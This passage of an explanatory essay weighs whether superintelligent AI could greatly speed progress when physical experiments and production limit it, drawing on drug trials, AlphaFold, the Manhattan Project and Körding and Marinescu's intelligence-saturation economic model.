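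He still predicts that AI could help biologists make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He imagines millions of copies of an AI, each cleverer than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter cells, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and he thinks AI could make them at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one year, because research needs a minimum number of rounds of experiments.

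Amodei also argues that many discoveries could have come years earlier. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. He says it took about 25 years for anyone to see that use for it. But developing the tool also required data and experiments. Japanese researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, without knowing what they were for. In 2005, three groups worked out that bacteria probably used them against viruses, largely by comparing them with databases of viral DNA. A better mind might have seen this sooner, once the databases were large enough. An experiment with yoghurt bacteria then confirmed the idea in 2007, and further laboratory work produced the editing tool in 2012. Extra intelligence could have shortened the delay, but nobody knows by how much.

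### Physics from a falling apple

The more a mind can learn from the data it has, the less new data it needs. Yudkowsky thinks people greatly underestimate how much can be learned from existing data. In his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*, a world full of Einsteins receives a picture from another universe every ten years and works out that universe's physics from a handful of them. He adds that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would consider general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading one.

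In principle, a small amount of data can distinguish between many theories. An observation that rules out half of the remaining theories provides one bit of information, and 30 such observations could pick out one theory from a billion. Most observations provide far less than one bit.

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, explains why a video of an apple is one of the less useful kind. The first few frames might show that the apple accelerates steadily, but later frames would only confirm it. Nothing in the video shows that masses attract each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each move about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, because of a slip in the arithmetic.) A gentle breeze pushes on them several billion times harder. An AI that had seen only the video would reasonably conclude that apples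 don't attract each other.

To measure that attraction in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. The classic evidence, which astronomers discovered from many decades of observations, is that Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree more per century than Newton's theory predicts.

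Defenders of the story reply that the basic laws of physics would fit into about a kilobyte of computer code, while a photograph contains megabytes of data. A superintelligence could also look for clues in the shadows, the colours and the drops of water on the apple. But a theory that explains a photograph has to describe the apple, the camera and the light as well as the laws, and many false theories would fit the same picture. The two pictures in titotal's post, for example, were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's nor Einstein's theory of gravity.

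Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would think of the right theory, but titotal shows that it could not tell the theory was right. Anyone who wants to build something has to know which theory to rely on, so titotal's point matters more to them. The point matters less for known physics, since titotal accepts that an AI with internet access could look up general relativity. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story read the aliens' physics papers and trick an alien into mixing chemicals for them. The dispute is therefore mainly about facts that nobody has measured yet.

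### From molecules to proteins

In a second post, titotal argued that calculation can't replace measurement in chemistry in general, even though quantum mechanics predicts in principle how any molecule will behave. The work needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. In one of the most trusted, the work grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a million times more computing power would allow molecules only about seven times as large. Faster approximations can handle much larger molecules, but chemists have to check them against experiments to find out where they go wrong.

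Critics answered that an AI doesn't need the exact calculation if it can find a shortcut. Protein structure prediction is the best example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Researchers tried for decades to calculate these shapes from the forces between atoms. AlphaFold instead learned from known protein shapes and from the sequences of related proteins in different species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Amino acids that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

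In a 2020 contest, AlphaFold predicted the shapes of most of the test proteins about as accurately as experiments measure them. By 2022, DeepMind had published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins. Finding a single protein's shape in the laboratory can take months or years.

AlphaFold's success depended on earlier experiments as well as clever inference. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein shapes that laboratories had measured since the 1950s and shared in a public archive. Repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion, at a commonly used estimate of $100,000 each. The contest also required new experiments, because the judges needed proteins whose shapes had not yet been published.

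A better learner might need fewer examples. Ahdritz and colleagues retrained OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold, without large parts of the training data, and it still worked surprisingly well. AlphaFold also produced more than a thousand predictions for every measured protein shape, so inference can make a set of experiments far more valuable. But this works only where somebody has already collected suitable data, and biologists have no comparable archive of what each possible drug does to a living person.

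### Speeding up a drug

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published estimates of how long a typical drug spends at each stage of development. The table shows what would happen if the thinking in each stage took no time. The shares of each stage spent on thinking are rough guesses, because nobody seems to have measured them.

| Stage | Years now | Share that is thinking | Years with instant thinking |
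|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that affects the target | 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Turning it into a promising drug | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Improving the drug | 2.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Phase 1 trial (safety in people) | 1.5 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Phase 2 trial (first test of benefit) | 2.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
| Phase 3 trial (large test of benefit) | 2.5 | 20% | 2.0 |
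| Approval and launch | 1.5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| Total | 13.5 | 33% | 9.0 |

If a third of the work is thinking, Amdahl's law implies that infinitely fast thinking would make development only 1.5 times faster, cutting it from 13.5 years to 9. Thinking ten times as fast would cut it to 9.45 years. Even if approval and everything before the safety tests were pure thought, the safety tests and trials would still take 6 years.

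The company Insilico Medicine reported that AI had helped it go from choosing a target for a lung disease to selecting a drug for testing in about 18 months. It published the drug's Phase 2 trial results in 2025, about four years after selecting it.

Better thinking could help more by choosing better drugs to test. Paul and colleagues estimate that only about 12 percent of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and that two thirds of those that enter Phase 2 fail there. If AI understood diseases well enough to double the success rate in Phase 2, the same number of drugs entering trials would yield twice as many new medicines, even if each one took just as long to develop.

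Amodei also argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so researchers need large studies to detect the benefit. A common rule for the number of patients needed in each half of a trial is

n = 16 / d²

where d is the average benefit divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results normally vary. If d is 0.2, each half needs 400 patients. A drug that works four times as well needs only 25.

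Small trials can miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Some benefits take a long time to appear. A trial testing whether a drug prevents dementia ten years later has to last ten years, unless a blood test or some other early sign reliably predicts who will develop dementia. AI might find such a sign in decades-old blood samples from people whose later health is known. Researchers would still have to show that a drug that improves the early sign also prevents the disease.

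In the fastest recent example, Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, thanks to many years of earlier research, and American regulators authorised it in December. Designing it instantly would therefore have saved two days out of about eleven months. Amodei thinks such vaccines could have been approved in two months, and that a drug that works very well could take about a year from start to finish.

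His forecast for biology depends heavily on that last figure. An AI could learn from only one complete round of drug development in a decade if each drug takes nine years, but from as many as ten if each takes one year. The forecast therefore depends as much on much faster trials as on much better thinking.

### What the atomic bomb cost

Mukunda's column in The Korea Times uses the Manhattan Project to argue that brilliant people need a great deal of physical help. The official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, *The New World* (1962), lists the project's costs up to the end of 1945:

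| Part of the project | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Heavy water plants and government overheads | 64 | 3% |

These figures confirm the 4 percent for Los Alamos and put the two production sites slightly above the column's 80 percent. But a site's cost doesn't show how important it was. Oppenheimer told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but also that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

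The physicists could not have done all their thinking in advance either. In 1944, tests on the first plutonium from a reactor showed that the simplest design for a plutonium bomb would not work, so Los Alamos had to switch to a much harder one. Nobody could have run those tests before a reactor had produced the plutonium.

On the other hand, the plants were so expensive partly because nobody knew the best way to enrich uranium, so the project paid for several methods at once. One Oak Ridge plant, Y-12, cost $478 million, a quarter of the project's budget, and its operators shut most of it down soon after the war because another method was cheaper. The project had also given up on gas centrifuges, whose modern versions use about a fiftieth as much electricity as that cheaper method. Cleverer engineers would still have needed plants to build the bomb, though perhaps much smaller ones.

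### A model with a ceiling

The neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply this idea to the whole economy. Körding and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide production into an intelligence part, which people could do remotely, and a physical part, which needs bodies, machines or someone's presence. Surgery counts as physical, even though it takes a lot of thought. Total output Y is

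Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is the physical input, I is the intelligence input, τ is the weight of the physical input, and ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, the two are complements, like planes and pilots. More intelligence then helps less and less if the physical input stays the same, an effect that Körding and Marinescu call intelligence saturation. In a shorter article, *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare it to baseball, where even an infinitely clever batter can't hit a ball that is out of reach.

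Their main version of the model sets τ to 0.2 and ρ to −2/3, and they also try values of ρ from −1 to −0.1. If P, I and Y all start at 1 and P never changes, the equation gives these outputs:

| Intelligence input | Output if ρ = −1 | Output if ρ = −2/3 | Output if ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 8.7 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 163 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 11.2 | about 10 million |

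Output has a ceiling in every case, but the ceiling can be 5 times today's output or 10 million times. We can therefore infer very little about how much AI could achieve from the fact that intelligence and physical work are complements. We would need to know ρ, and nobody has measured it directly. Körding and Marinescu took their value from research on how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with machines. They chose τ to illustrate one possible path for wages, so the elevenfold ceiling is an example rather than a forecast.

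The model assumes that AI can eventually do every intelligence task, that machines can't profitably replace people in physical work, and that workers can change jobs at no cost. In the model, automation pushes wages up by making the economy more productive, which raises the value of the remaining human work. It also pushes them down by moving people into physical jobs, where more workers share the same equipment. In the main version, with a fixed amount of AI, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and then level off. If virtual services can easily replace physical ones (ρ above zero), wages can dip during automation but later grow without limit.

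In the version where ρ is the same for the whole economy and for physical production, automation can lower wages only if it moves workers out of intelligence jobs. Economists can watch for that shift before wages start to fall.

### Can robots raise the ceiling?

P doesn't have to stay fixed. A reader of Körding and Marinescu's article objected that AI could design robots and the factories that make them. Körding and Marinescu accept that robots might one day replace people in physical work on a large scale, but they expect progress to be slow. By the figures they cite, the average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. At that rate, about 5 percent a year, the price halves every 13 years, while the price of having AI do a given task halves about every six months. America's stock of productive capital has also grown slowly, at 3.4 percent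 a year since 1987, which doubles it in about 21 years.

These rates come from an economy that people run, and a superintelligence might do much better. In wartime, American production of military aircraft rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling each year on average. But manufacturers could convert existing factories and hire millions of workers. A large manufacturing project in the United States now takes an average of 25.6 months to build.

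The world had about 4.7 million industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. If the number doubled every two years, it would reach a billion in about 15 years. At the wartime pace, it would take about eight years. Both rates are far faster than the recent growth of about 9 percent a year. The estimates also leave out the time needed to build the mines and power stations that so many robots would require. Robots could therefore remove much of the physical limit within a decade or two of becoming good enough to do most physical jobs, but probably not within months.

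Better experiments could help sooner, because they often need only small equipment. Mukunda describes how Samuel Langley tried to build an aeroplane in 1903 with $50,000 of government money and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers'. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac river. The Wrights had tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. Mukunda tells the story to show that intelligence depends on feedback, but it also shows how a well-chosen experiment can replace a lot of physical work, since the Wrights didn't have to build an aeroplane to test each shape. However, the small test has to resemble the real thing, and Langley's design failed because what worked in his models did not work at full size.

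The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is more pessimistic. He argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* that no amount of intelligence can fully simulate how real materials behave, so inventors will always have to build things, watch them fail and try again. This claim is too strong as a general rule, because engineers already replace many physical tests with simulations that they have checked against real results. A better simulation can spare inventors several rounds of failure even if it is imperfect.

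His example of clean water is harder to answer. We already know what a good city water system looks like. Poor cities lack one because residents don't want to pay more, water workers fear losing their jobs, and armed gangs profit from selling water at high prices. Robots could lay the pipes faster, but they would not settle those conflicts. A very persuasive AI might help, but the effects Hackenburg and colleagues measured were much too small and short-lived to suggest it could settle them easily.

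### Weak returns or slow adoption?

The economy of 2026 seems to support the sceptics, given the unremarkable productivity growth that Smith described on Noahpinion. The Korea Times reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend about $760 billion on equipment and buildings this year, equal to 2 to 3 percent of the American economy. Building a data centre adds to national output even if nobody uses it productively, so some of the growth may come from building AI rather than using it.

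Most studies of how AI affects workers concern older and much weaker systems. Körding and Marinescu cite experiments in which AI made people 15 to 56 percent more productive at particular tasks, but studies of the whole workforce found far smaller gains. In Denmark, workers who used chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and this did not change how many people their employers hired. In an American survey from late 2024, AI users reported saving 5.4 percent of their time, which came to 1.4 percent across all workers, including those who did not use AI.

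The American figures help distinguish slow adoption from weak returns. If everyone had used AI and saved as much time as the existing users, the total time saved would have risen from 1.4 to 5.4 percent. Slow adoption therefore prevented almost three quarters of the possible gain. But even 5.4 percent is modest, perhaps because AI wasn't much help or because people used it for only a few tasks.

Firms can also take a long time to reorganise around a useful technology. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1900. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else the same. The big gains came in the 1920s, after they had given each machine its own motor and redesigned their factories. A study in 1900 would have found that electricity did little for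 productivity.

Smith makes a similar point in a later essay on Noahpinion. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machines which suggests that a technology does little until it is useful enough to be worth adopting. Productivity then rises rapidly wherever people adopt it, but soon levels off. If AI follows this pattern, steady improvements in the models could have little visible effect for years and then a large effect, at different times in different industries.

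The large gains inside AI companies don't show whether slow adoption or the need for physical work is limiting gains elsewhere. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold, as we would expect if slow adoption were holding back everyone else. But software involves very little physical work, so Körding and Marinescu's model would predict large gains there too.

A better test would compare firms that do similar physical work but have adopted AI to different degrees, such as two hospital groups or two builders. If the firms that reorganise around AI far outperform the others, the small effects so far are mainly due to slow adoption. Körding and Marinescu cite a 2025 report in which only 5 percent of firms had successfully introduced AI tools made for their own business, so there have been few such firms to study. If many more firms reorganise and still gain little,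 weak returns will be the better explanation.
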